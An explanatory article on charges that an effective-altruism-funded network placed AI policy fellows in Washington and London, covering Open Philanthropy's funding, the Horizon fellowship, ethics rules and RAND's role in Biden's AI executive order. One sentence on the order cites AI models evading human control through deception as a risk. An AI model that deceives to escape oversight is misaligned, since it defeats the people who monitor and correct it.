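# Charges of effective-altruist influence over AI policy staff in Washington and London

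## Effective altruism, its main funder and the AI staff shortage in government

In 2023 and 2024, reporters, campaigners and legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom charged that a philanthropic network had placed its own people where governments made AI policy. The network had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and its largest funder was the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The critics said these placements explained why officials had begun to take catastrophic risk seriously. Catastrophic risk is the risk that advanced AI causes mass death or an irreversible loss of human control. Its extreme form is existential risk, the possibility that humanity dies out or never recovers. Politico's reporting in the autumn of 2023 started much of the dispute. Senate inquiries followed, and by September 2026 Trump administration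 officials were attacking the movement by name.

### How part of the movement came to AI

Effective altruism began among philosophers at Oxford. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. Supporters at first favoured charities in global health, where a donor can estimate with some confidence what it costs to save a life.

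The same habit of comparing causes later led some members to AI. Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, ranks causes by importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money the problem already attracts) and tractability (how much further money would help) (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Anyone who sees even a small chance that advanced AI could kill everyone will score the problem very high on importance, and higher still if they count the people who would otherwise live in later centuries, as many effective altruists do. In the mid-2010s hardly any donors paid for work on the problem, so it scored high on neglectedness too.

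The first number is the weak point, because nobody can count deaths from a hypothetical catastrophe the way a malaria charity counts deaths from malaria. Coefficient Giving itself says it finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants less useful when a goal is as hard to measure as a lower probability of a global catastrophe, so it relies on qualitative comparison. Such grants therefore depend heavily on judgment, and critics later asked whose judgment it was.

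Only part of the movement turned to AI. Open Philanthropy also paid for late-stage trials of a malaria vaccine, campaigns to build more housing and work on farm animal welfare. But the members who did turn to AI often made it their career, and Forlini notes that many went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which were building the systems they feared.

The movement's name suffered badly in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed with billions of dollars of its customers' money missing. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the best-known effective altruist in business and had said that the point of getting rich was to give the money away. FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, had made grants for AI safety among other causes, and its staff resigned within days. FTX had also put $500 million into Anthropic. As Fortune (2025) reported, the sale of that stake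 brought in $884 million in 2024, which went towards repaying customers. Bankman-Fried's trial opened in October 2023, and a jury returned a fraud conviction a month later. Politico's report on AI fellows in Washington came out in the middle of the trial, so a good many readers probably met effective altruism as the creed of a man in the dock. Organisations that hope for gifts from Anthropic's newly rich staff still have "the spectre of FTX" in mind, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

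### Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and Anthropic

Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It started as a partnership between the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became a separate organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). By November 2025 it had helped the couple give away over $4 billion. Other donors supplied a little over $100 million in 2024. A later profile, Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, put the organisation's total at $7 billion, still mostly from the couple.

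Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's main funder, began making AI safety grants in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, when the field was tiny. Because it started so early and spent so much, it became connected to a large part of the profession. By 2023, AI safety specialists commonly had received one of its grants or worked for an organization it funded.

Open Philanthropy's ties to the AI companies are of different kinds, and the later accusations often conflated them. In March 2017 it granted OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, $30 million over three years. The grant bought no shares but came with a board seat, which Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, held until 2021. In its notice of the grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and that her brother Dario, an OpenAI researcher, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy.

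In 2021 the Amodeis and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly. Most of the early staff came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism (Nolan, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026). Moskovitz was a major investor in the first funding round, which raised $124 million (Washington Examiner, *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, 2026). His investment was private and separate from Open Philanthropy's grants, but critics could still point out that one couple paid for much of the policy work on AI risk and also owned part of a company that new rules would affect. Karnofsky's position was awkward too, since he had by then married one of Anthropic's founders.

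Moskovitz and Tuna gave up their Anthropic shares in early 2025. The Washington Examiner values the stake at roughly $500 million at the time and says it went to Moskovitz's charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times article of 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, which says only that the couple moved the stake into a nonprofit their spokesman declined to name. By November 2026 the stake was worth billions. The Times article also describes Moskovitz as a former non-voting observer on Anthropic's board and includes a statement from him that AI "is moving too fast" and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

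The couple still owned the shares throughout 2023 and 2024, when critics first pressed the matter. The later transfer ended their prospect of personal profit, though whichever nonprofit holds the stake still gains when Anthropic does. A plea to slow down, made in 2026 by someone who no longer stood to profit, is weak evidence of what that person wanted from Washington three years earlier.

### Who advises governments, and who pays them

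In 1974 Congress set up its own nonpartisan research body, the Office of Technology Assessment, which studied subjects from acid rain to polygraphs. House Speaker Newt Gingrich closed it in 1995. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, argues that members have relied on industry ever since, and reports that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members. Moran writes for a campaign group that wants the office back, and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, has built up a technology assessment team since 2019. The fall in ordinary staff is harder to dispute. Between 1979 and 2015 House offices lost 3,040 staffers and the Senate lost 35 positions, according to a Brookings Institution count cited in *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, an investigation by the watchdog Project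 On Government Oversight (POGO).

The British government had a similar shortage. When the National Audit Office surveyed government bodies in autumn 2023, 70% of respondents named a lack of skills as a barrier to using AI. Pay was part of the problem, because people who understood frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) could earn several times a civil service salary at the companies that built it.

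An office in this position will welcome a fellow, a person who comes for a limited term, often on a salary from an outside body. In the federal agencies the usual legal route is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970, under which universities and nonprofits can lend staff to government. The governing regulation, eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), works as follows:

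- The lender must be a state, local or tribal government, a university, a federally funded research centre or another eligible organisation. A nonprofit qualifies if one of its main functions is to offer advice, research or similar services on public management to governments or universities, and the agency that wants the person certifies this.
- The person must have held a career position with the lender for at least 90 days.
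- Agency, lender and employee sign a written agreement for up to two years, which they can extend by two more.

Under the federal personnel office's guide, OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, the agency "may agree to pay all, some, or none" of the cost of a posting. The guide recommends that whichever side benefits more should pay the larger share. An IPA posting therefore does not by itself mean that a private donor is paying a public official. The Washington Examiner's documents show that Benjamin Buchanan, whom the Biden White House borrowed from Georgetown University to work on AI policy, stayed on Georgetown's payroll and that the government reimbursed the university every month. His centre at Georgetown, though, was funded almost entirely by Open Philanthropy grants, which came to $97 million between 2019 and 2021.

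Borrowed staff must obey federal conflict-of-interest law. According to OPM's summary, they may not take part in a matter in which they, their immediate family, a partner or the organisation they are connected with has a financial interest. The summary does not mention the organisation's donors or the shares they own, which are the focus of much of the argument about Open Philanthropy.

Early coverage did not clearly distinguish the rules for Congress from those for federal agencies. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, cited Politico's finding that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, including the fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Lazzaro wrote that the IPA permits this both on Capitol Hill and in the agencies. But the IPA regulation's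 list of eligible federal bodies, which includes the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, does not name the offices of members or committees, which have their own rules.

The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) generally bans private payment for official work but exempts fellowships that mainly serve the fellow's education and give no undue advantage to special interests. Members should not give fellows duties that bring the sponsor any "direct or indirect benefit". The Senate has a similar restriction and also requires disclosure forms, which the House does not. POGO examined one large programme, run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and found both required forms for only 30% of the 230 Senate placements listed in its directory from 2008 to 2018. Even a complete form may name only the programme that pays the fellow, not the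 donor who funds the programme. POGO's figures predate the AI fellowships and so are not evidence that any AI fellow broke a rule, but they show that Congress had tolerated loose oversight of outside-paid staff for years before anyone linked the issue to effective altruism.

### Spring and summer 2023

Before 2023, few legislators in either country had thought much about catastrophic risk from AI. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March that year. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. At the start of May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. On 16 May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that government should license the most capable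 models. On 24 May the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, and the three company heads Sunak had just met. The statement contained no evidence and proposed no policy. Its influence came from its signatories, because officials who raised the risk of extinction could now cite the technology's inventors and the heads of companies selling it.

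Open Philanthropy had given grants to the Center for AI Safety, so its money helped produce the center's widely quoted statement that year. The money is much less likely to explain Hinton's opinion, which he formed after decades of research at universities and at Google. Governments moved quickly in any case. In June Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety and appointed a chair for what became the Frontier AI Taskforce. In July the White House secured voluntary safety commitments from seven companies, and in September the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened a series of closed forums on AI. When Politico published its report on the fellows in October, both governments already had catastrophic risk on their agendas.

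### Three different accusations

Critics of the network have made three charges, often in the same breath.

Critics charge that the network has a conflict of interest because its advice serves AI companies in which its funders have a stake. Senator Ted Cruz made this charge in 2024, in letters claiming that large AI companies were steering the Biden administration's policy from the inside to hold back competitors.

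The distraction charge is that talk of catastrophic risk draws attention away from harms from systems already in use, such as bias, loss of privacy and disinformation. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other critics of large language models made this charge against the pause letter in March 2023, before the reporting on fellows.

The ideology charge is that officials' view of AI risk comes from a movement's beliefs rather than from evidence. The Trump administration favours this charge most. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary whom Forlini quotes, called the movement's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian".

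Politico's article joined the first two. In the passage that Lazzaro quotes, critics fear that long-term risk will crowd out nearer-term legislation that would constrain technology companies now. By their account, the network spares the companies regulation, while by Cruz's account it subjects everyone to regulation, to the advantage of the companies already in the lead. Both charges allege a conflict of interest, but they predict opposite advice on any given bill.

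A hypothetical case shows how the charges differ. An adviser in a senator's office is paid by a foundation whose donor owns shares in an AI developer, and she urges the senator to require a licence for frontier models. If the licence would keep out the developer's smaller rivals, the conflict-of-interest charge has a basis, even if she is sincere. If the donor had never owned the shares, that charge would not apply, but the senator may still have spent time on licensing that was needed for a bill on biased hiring software, which is the distraction charge. Only the ideology charge would remain if the senator had passed both bills but the adviser had taken her view of AI from friends in the movement and could name no finding that would change it.

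Each charge would need its own proof. Share registers and disclosure forms are relevant to the first, and committee calendars and bill texts to the second. To prove the third, a critic would have to know how the adviser formed her opinion, which outsiders have mostly had to guess from her employment history.

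## The Horizon fellows in Congress and federal agencies

Politico's October 2023 report centred on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit that trains specialists in AI and biotechnology, helps them find a post in a government office or think tank, and pays them while they work there. Horizon had been an independent organisation for about a year at the time.

Many readers learned of the charge second-hand. A few days after Politico published its article, Lazzaro summarized it in a Fortune newsletter and listed the offices where Open Philanthropy was paying for fellows. Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans, were helping Chuck Schumer with AI legislation, and each of the three senators had a fellow who worked on AI or a related subject. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat on the Judiciary Committee who had just set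 out plans for licensing AI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, on the House Science Committee and on the Senate Commerce Committee.

The detail that looks worst is that Blumenthal's fellow had come to Congress straight from OpenAI. But the senator hardly needed a fellow to bring the company's wish for licensing into his plan, because Sam Altman had already made that request in person at a hearing Blumenthal chaired. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, said in an interview, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), that some people who leave the big AI companies are quite critical of them because of what they saw there. That is true of some, but it doesn't show whether Blumenthal's fellow was one of them.

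Lazzaro also wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". But in 2022 Open Philanthropy published the names, past jobs and hosts of all 15 members of the first class, including Heinrich's fellow, an astrophysicist who had come from the chipmaker Nvidia. Ten of the 15 went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to Congress. Ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity. Still, a lobbyist or a junior official who met one of the fellows may well not have known who paid the fellow's salary.

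The same list allows a rough check on the ideology charge. Three of the 15 had worked at centres that study existential or long-term risk (two at British universities and the Center on Long-Term Risk), and all three went to think tanks. About as many had a background in present harms: one had worked on bias in AI at the Census Bureau, another had researched algorithmic fairness, and the fellow on a Senate Commerce subcommittee had been a consumer-protection paralegal at the Federal Trade Commission. Résumés are a poor guide to belief, and effective altruists also give priority to biosecurity, so the five biosecurity fellows may belong on the catastrophic-risk side. Still, a class chosen to spread one doctrine through government would probably have less varied backgrounds.

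Semafor's later article *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* describes the Politico report as being about fellows in "Senate Democratic offices", although two of the four senators on Lazzaro's list were Republicans.

### From application to placement

Horizon's call for the 2027 class describes each step and is reprinted in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal Government* (2026).

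Applicants answer written questions, attend interviews, supply references and do a short paid work test. Horizon wants evidence that they know their technology, whether from a job, a research project or serious private study, but does not ask for policy experience. Successful applicants join at one of three levels. Junior fellows usually have less than three years of full-time work experience and can be placed only at think tanks. Fellows have at least three years of experience or a doctorate. The senior level, new for 2027, is for people with at least twelve years of experience, whom Horizon expects to lead workstreams and advise senior decision-makers.

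Training runs from January to March, part-time and mostly remote, so that people can keep their jobs. It covers how the federal government works, memo writing and policy analysis, and ends with a weekend in Washington where fellows meet dozens of specialists. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that guest speakers taught part of the course and that Horizon does not "impart policy positions".

In April and May the fellows look for a host. They decide which offices to approach, while Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and prepares them for interviews. Each office decides whether to make an offer, so neither Horizon nor a donor can place someone in a senator's office without the agreement of the senator's staff. Horizon's introductions may still matter a good deal to a fellow who knows nobody in Washington. Horizon says nearly every fellow finds a place and most get several offers.

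Once the placement starts, Horizon pays the salary and benefits, and the host directs and supervises all the work. For 2027 the base salaries are $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows, plus $17,000 towards benefits. In 2023 there were only two levels, with salaries of $70,000 and $105,000. Zwetsloot said at the time that Horizon tried not to pay so much that it would attract people unwilling to live on a government salary later. The standard rate has since risen by about a quarter. A junior placement lasts six months and the others a year, with the chance of a second term.

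According to Horizon, over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time jobs in policy and government, some of them at the State Department and the Department of War. The Washington Examiner takes this figure to mean that a temporary placement can turn into lasting influence. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, treats it as the reason to donate in its evaluation, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former fellows and other people in Washington policy, and found that everyone who had finished the fellowship by then had stayed in policy or public service. It did not try to measure whether this made any policy better or worse.

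Founders Pledge counted more than 50 placements at the time of its evaluation. Horizon counted more than 80 since 2022 in an early 2026 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, and by July 2026 its call for applicants cited a community of over 100 fellows and alumni. By then it had also opened a faster scheme, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, to place experienced people in executive branch offices.

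Offices accept these fellows because they have few specialists of their own. As late as October 2026, no House member seemed to have a personal staffer working only on AI (Irwin 2026, *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign...*). Founders Pledge, making the case for Horizon, quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that on AI Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing". Cruz later demanded answers about outside-funded AI fellows. Zwetsloot agrees that fellowships are not a lasting solution and told the Chronicle that government needs permanent in-house expertise.

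### Who pays for Horizon

Horizon began as a project inside Open Philanthropy. Zwetsloot, a political scientist, had worked at OpenAI for a few months as a contractor and then helped launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown centre that Open Philanthropy funded. While hiring for CSET, Zwetsloot met technical people who knew AI well but had never worked in policy. Such people were risky to hire, and there were few programmes to send them to. Open Philanthropy agreed to try a fellowship, and housed it for the first cycle because Zwetsloot had no nonprofit to run it through. Zwetsloot describes the relationship as "really hands-off" from the start.

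Open Philanthropy's first contribution was $2.9 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, the main investigation of Horizon since Politico's. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave another $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year on its own, so the 2023 money alone would have lasted more than four years at that rate.

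Zwetsloot said in November 2023 that Horizon had always planned for Open Philanthropy to be one of several funders. The Chronicle named two others, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation, and the Examiner reports that the Silicon Valley Community Foundation has passed millions more to Horizon since its founding. Horizon was legally separate from Open Philanthropy in 2023, but most of its known income that year still came from the couple who were Open Philanthropy's main funders.

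Horizon's later funding is harder to trace. The two largest 2024 gifts listed in *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile that the grants database Grantable compiled from tax filings, are $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both organisations run donor-advised funds, which let donors pay in money, take the tax deduction immediately and later recommend where the money should go. The public filing names only the fund, so the $10.9 million could have come from Moskovitz and Tuna, from people with no ties to effective altruism, or from someone with a stake in an AI company. These filings therefore cannot establish whether Horizon still depends on the couple or has broadened its support. A list of donors and amounts from Horizon would settle the question.

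### POGO's objection and Horizon's reply

Tim Stretton, who directs congressional oversight work at the Project On Government Oversight, told the Examiner that Horizon's fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest. He called the arrangement a conflict of interest and described it as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress", where they might write the laws for their own field.

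Horizon answered that "we do not take or advance particular policy positions". It said that its fellows and donors come from across the political spectrum, and that the host organisation decides what a fellow does. It also says it does not screen applicants for ideology. Zwetsloot says a written policy requires Horizon to refuse money from donors who seem to want particular policy outcomes.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Stretton objects to the arrangement itself, which doesn't require proof that a fellow gave slanted advice. Federal conflict-of-interest law likewise applies whether or not a stake would have swayed the official. Most of the facts relevant to this objection are public. Moskovitz and Tuna owned part of Anthropic until early 2025, their foundation paid for much of Horizon, and Horizon's fellows worked on AI bills.

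Stretton has a point about the fellows of those years, though "industry" overstates it. Neither Horizon's director nor the Examiner named an AI company as a donor. The interest belonged to a donor two steps away from the fellow. The fellow had no share in it and answered to a supervisor who had no connection with it. That conflict is weaker than a company employee's would be, and disclosing it to the host office and the public would deal with much of it.

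Horizon's reply addresses whether anyone skewed the advice, but it proves less than it seems to, because an organisation can take no positions and still admit mostly people who share one. This can happen without screening, because applicants select themselves. The effective-altruism movement's own website listed the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under the heading "Global catastrophic risks", where people who already worry about such risks would come across it. Binghamton University and Rutgers University also circulated the next year's call to their students, which widens the pool of applicants, but only Horizon knows who applied and from where.

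Several kinds of evidence could show whether the programme has a slant, and outsiders can see only some of them.

| Evidence | What it could show | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|
| Applications, including the rejected ones | Whether Horizon favours people who fear catastrophic risk | No |
| Training syllabus and list of speakers | Whether fellows hear more than one view of AI | In outline only |
| Names of fellows and their hosts | Which offices and committees have had fellows | Yes, on Horizon's website |
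| Donors and amounts | Who might gain from a fellow's advice | In part, because donor-advised funds hide the giver |
| Memos and draft bills in the host office | Whether a fellow changed the office's position | Rarely |

The evidence in the last row would matter most. The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to Congress, and federal agencies may withhold records of internal deliberations, so a reporter who asks what a fellow wrote depends on the office's willingness to share it.

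Bills and co-sponsorships are public, so a researcher could compare members who had a Horizon fellow with similar members who did not. But an office asks for an AI fellow when it already cares about AI. Heinrich helped found the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, three years before the fellow arrived. If his office then did more on AI than others, the fellow might have been the cause, or the office might have done the same work anyway because it was already interested. A careful study would look at changes within the same office and would need many more cases than Politico had in 2023.

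### Export controls and the GAIN AI Act

In 2025 the Washington Examiner reviewed three years of placements and counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, with others at the Defense and Commerce Departments and the White House. The think tanks that had taken fellows included RAND and the conservative Heritage Foundation. These placements weaken the claim that the programme is for Democratic staffers, but they don't address the charge about ideology, since a person can hold any view of catastrophic risk and work for either party.

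The Examiner's evidence about what fellows did concerns export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China. Many effective altruists support these controls because they fear what the Chinese government might do with powerful AI and doubt that Chinese developers would take enough care. The Examiner found two profiles on Horizon's site that mention them. One fellow, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had done work "supporting export controls". Another, at the Bureau of Industry and Security, had studied "export controls and their ability to mitigate converged AI and bio risks". Both fellows received offers to continue in government.

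Work on export controls is weak evidence of influence by itself. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the controls and the House Foreign Affairs Committee oversees them, so almost anyone who worked on technology in either place would have dealt with them. The second profile is stronger evidence because it ties the controls to AI-assisted biological weapons, a danger that people in the movement had stressed for years. That fellow's research question looks like one Open Philanthropy would have wanted someone to ask, though a government worried about bioterrorism has its own reasons to ask it.

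The Examiner's most specific example is the GAIN AI Act. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the bill in August 2025. It would have amended the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. The Senate included the bill in its version of the annual defence act, but negotiators left it out of the final text that December. The Examiner asked Banks's office whether the fellow had helped shape the bill and got no answer.

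Congressional offices often ignore reporters' questions, and the silence here is consistent with the fellow having written the whole bill, having had no part in it, or anything in between. The Examiner notes that Banks's office, together with that of the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, had already drafted letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. Because Banks was hosting the fellow when his office drafted them, the letters are not good evidence that he held these views independently. His record on China and chips from before the fellow arrived would be better evidence, but the Examiner does not cover it. Its reporting establishes that the fellow had an opportunity to influence the bill.

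Even if the fellow wrote every line of the bill, each charge would still have problems. A rule that gives American buyers priority helps companies that need a great many chips, including Anthropic. But Moskovitz and Tuna had given up their Anthropic shares earlier that year, so they no longer had the personal stake behind the conflict-of-interest charge. Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose company would also have gained priority, had argued that American firms were not short of high-end chips. As for the ideology charge, the Examiner itself reports that national security hawks also want export controls, to keep China from using AI to strengthen its armed forces. A hawk who had never thought about human extinction could have written the same bill, so no one can tell from its text which motive lay behind it.

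Some fellows reject the movement's view of AI. A source close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows disagree about both export controls and effective altruism. This is weak evidence, because the source is anonymous and friendly to the organisation, but the Examiner also reports that some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation. Those essays are strong evidence that Horizon does not demand agreement from everyone it accepts. They don't show how common such views are among more than 80 people, and a programme with a few outspoken dissenters could still lean heavily one way. An anonymous survey of each class, before training and again after placement, would measure this better and cost Horizon very little.

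### TechCongress, AAAS and company money

Technology fellows paid by outside groups were working in Congress before Horizon's program began. TechCongress, a nonprofit that started in 2015, has placed computer scientists and engineers in congressional offices since 2016, 130 of them by its own count. TechCongress' *About Us* lists safeguards that the group says go well beyond what congressional ethics rules require: it takes no money from technology companies or other corporations, no single funder may supply more than 25% of its budget, and funders have no say over who becomes a fellow, what the training covers or which offices take part. One of its larger backers has been the Knight Foundation, which gave $1 million in 2018 and $2.25 million in 2022, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *TechCongress Congressional Innovation Fellowship* (2021).

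Horizon would have failed the 25% test by a wide margin in 2023. For $11.8 million to be a quarter of its budget, Horizon would have needed a budget of about $47 million, and it had spent under $3 million the year before. Even if the gift was meant to last four years, Horizon would have needed a budget of nearly $12 million a year to stay within the limit. Horizon's own safeguard, as Zwetsloot described it, depends on the donor's purpose. That is harder for an outsider to check than a percentage, and it would not exclude a donor who funds the programme because its usual applicants already agree with them.

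The programmes also treat applicants' opinions differently. TechCongress says it avoids candidates with narrow "policy objectives, or agendas", while Horizon says it does not screen for ideology. If Horizon never asks what applicants think, it cannot notice when a class leans heavily towards one view. TechCongress has to decide what counts as an agenda, and someone who has studied one danger for ten years may seem to have one.

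TechCongress and Horizon fellows choose their offices in similar ways. A TechCongress fellow picks a placement with the programme and then reports to a senior member of the office's staff, according to a job notice from TechCongress (2026). Horizon fellows make their own choice with Horizon's help. TechCongress also has a party-balance rule and says it has placed equal numbers of fellows with Republicans and Democrats in recent years. Horizon mentions no such rule, and its congressional placements have tilted towards Republicans.

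Both organisations publish their fellows' placements. TechCongress's *Where They're Serving* names the office of each of the 15 fellows for 2026 and lists the topics the class will cover, including export controls. TechCongress's *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows* records that a 2025 fellow worked on export controls for the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that the committee then hired a fellow from that year's class to handle the same subject. The Examiner found almost exactly this pattern suspicious in Horizon's case, where a fellow at the same committee worked on the same policy and received an offer to stay. The similarity suggests that the committee's own needs explain much of the pattern. The comparison is imperfect because the two programmes recruit from overlapping circles. TechCongress's 2025 fellow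 in Senator Cynthia Lummis's office, for instance, had published AI research at CSET.

Horizon pays its fellows more than TechCongress does. TechCongress's *The Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship* lists pay of $96,750 a year, plus help with health insurance, for mid-career senior fellows. In 2027, Horizon will pay its standard fellows a third more than that and its senior fellows about twice as much. Generous pay allows a wider range of people to afford to take part. It also gives Horizon an advantage over other programmes in recruiting specialists, which its donors ultimately fund.

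The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs a much larger and older scheme than Horizon's, with fellows in all three branches of government. POGO found many of the AAAS scheme's Senate disclosure forms missing. In 2023 AAAS added a "rapid response" group of AI specialists for Congress, which Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia helped pay for. The group continues as the Legislative Branch Cohort in AI, according to a notice from Vanderbilt University (2025).

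The conflict-of-interest charge applies more clearly to the AAAS group than to Horizon. The companies that contributed to the AAAS group would have to obey any AI law Congress passed, and AAAS was the only intermediary between them and the fellows. Horizon's money came from a foundation whose donors owned shares in one developer. AAAS's long history and broad membership offer some protection, since no company can easily influence an organisation that has placed scientists in government for fifty years. But a critic who objects to Horizon because its funders had a stake in AI should object at least as strongly to fellows whose funders build it. A critic who objects only to Horizon is probably more worried about the beliefs of its founders and donors.

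## RAND and President Biden's executive order on AI

In December 2023 Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that had received Open Philanthropy money, had helped to write President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, the broadest federal policy on the technology up to then. RAND is far older and bigger than Horizon. It has done research for the American government for about 75 years and manages four federally funded research centres on national and homeland security.

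### What the order required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of its 36 pages directed federal agencies to write guidance, studies and plans, on subjects ranging from housing discrimination to visas for researchers. Section 4, on safety and security, also directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The legal basis for the reporting requirement was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence.

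The official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), defines such a model as a broadly useful one, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could do well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples are helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Companies had to tell the government:

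- what training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how they guarded them
- how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous flaws, and what the company had done in response.

Nobody can tell from a model's design how dangerous it will be, so the order used computing power as a stand-in until the Commerce Department set its own criteria. The rules applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

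Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second in one data centre, which ChinaTalk's *AI Executive Order* equated with about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At full speed, such a cluster would need a little under twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs reach only part of the theoretical speed, so a month is more realistic. The government would therefore learn of any site capable of training a reportable model within weeks.

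The order did not require companies to get a licence, and it gave no official the power to stop a release, so a company could report an alarming test result and still sell the model.

The order's text only partly supports the charge that catastrophic risk distracted from present harms. Its eight principles include civil rights, workers, consumers and privacy, so present harms were not left out. But the duties that bound companies were nearly all in section 4, while the parts on discrimination mostly instructed agencies. One likely legal reason is that the Defense Production Act exists for national defence, and the White House would have had trouble applying it to biased hiring software.

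### What RAND did

Jason Matheny has run RAND since July 2022. According to the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) that he gave to Congress, he had previously directed the research agency of the US intelligence services (IARPA), been the founding director of CSET at Georgetown, and led White House policy on technology and national security. Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, had also worked at IARPA and in the White House. VentureBeat reported in December 2023 that Politico had called both men well-known effective altruists.

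In 2017, Matheny told an effective-altruist audience that government jobs offered "a lot of low-hanging fruit" for people in the movement, and that even fairly junior posts carried great influence. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* drew new attention to the speech in September 2025. The speech is good evidence that Matheny wanted effective altruists in government, but he gave it six years before the order and did not say what any of them should write. A RAND spokesperson told Fox that Matheny was interested in encouraging talented young people to enter public service.

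Most of what the public knows about RAND's part in the order comes from Politico. Days before Biden signed the order, Matheny said at an internal meeting that RAND had helped the White House draft it. A spokesperson later described RAND's contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Senator Ted Cruz repeated both statements in a September 2024 letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. RAND told Fox that Matheny personally had "no role" in crafting the order, but that its researchers had supplied technical expertise and analysis when policymakers asked. These accounts are compatible if Matheny's staff did the work and he only told colleagues about it.

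The stronger account is that Alstott and others at RAND gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4. Cruz's letter takes this from Politico and names nobody who said it. Politico also quoted an unnamed AI researcher who said that RAND had stopped giving technical assistance and become an "influence operation" by acting as "initial recommender for key provisions". The conservative site Liberty Nation repeated the researcher's words.

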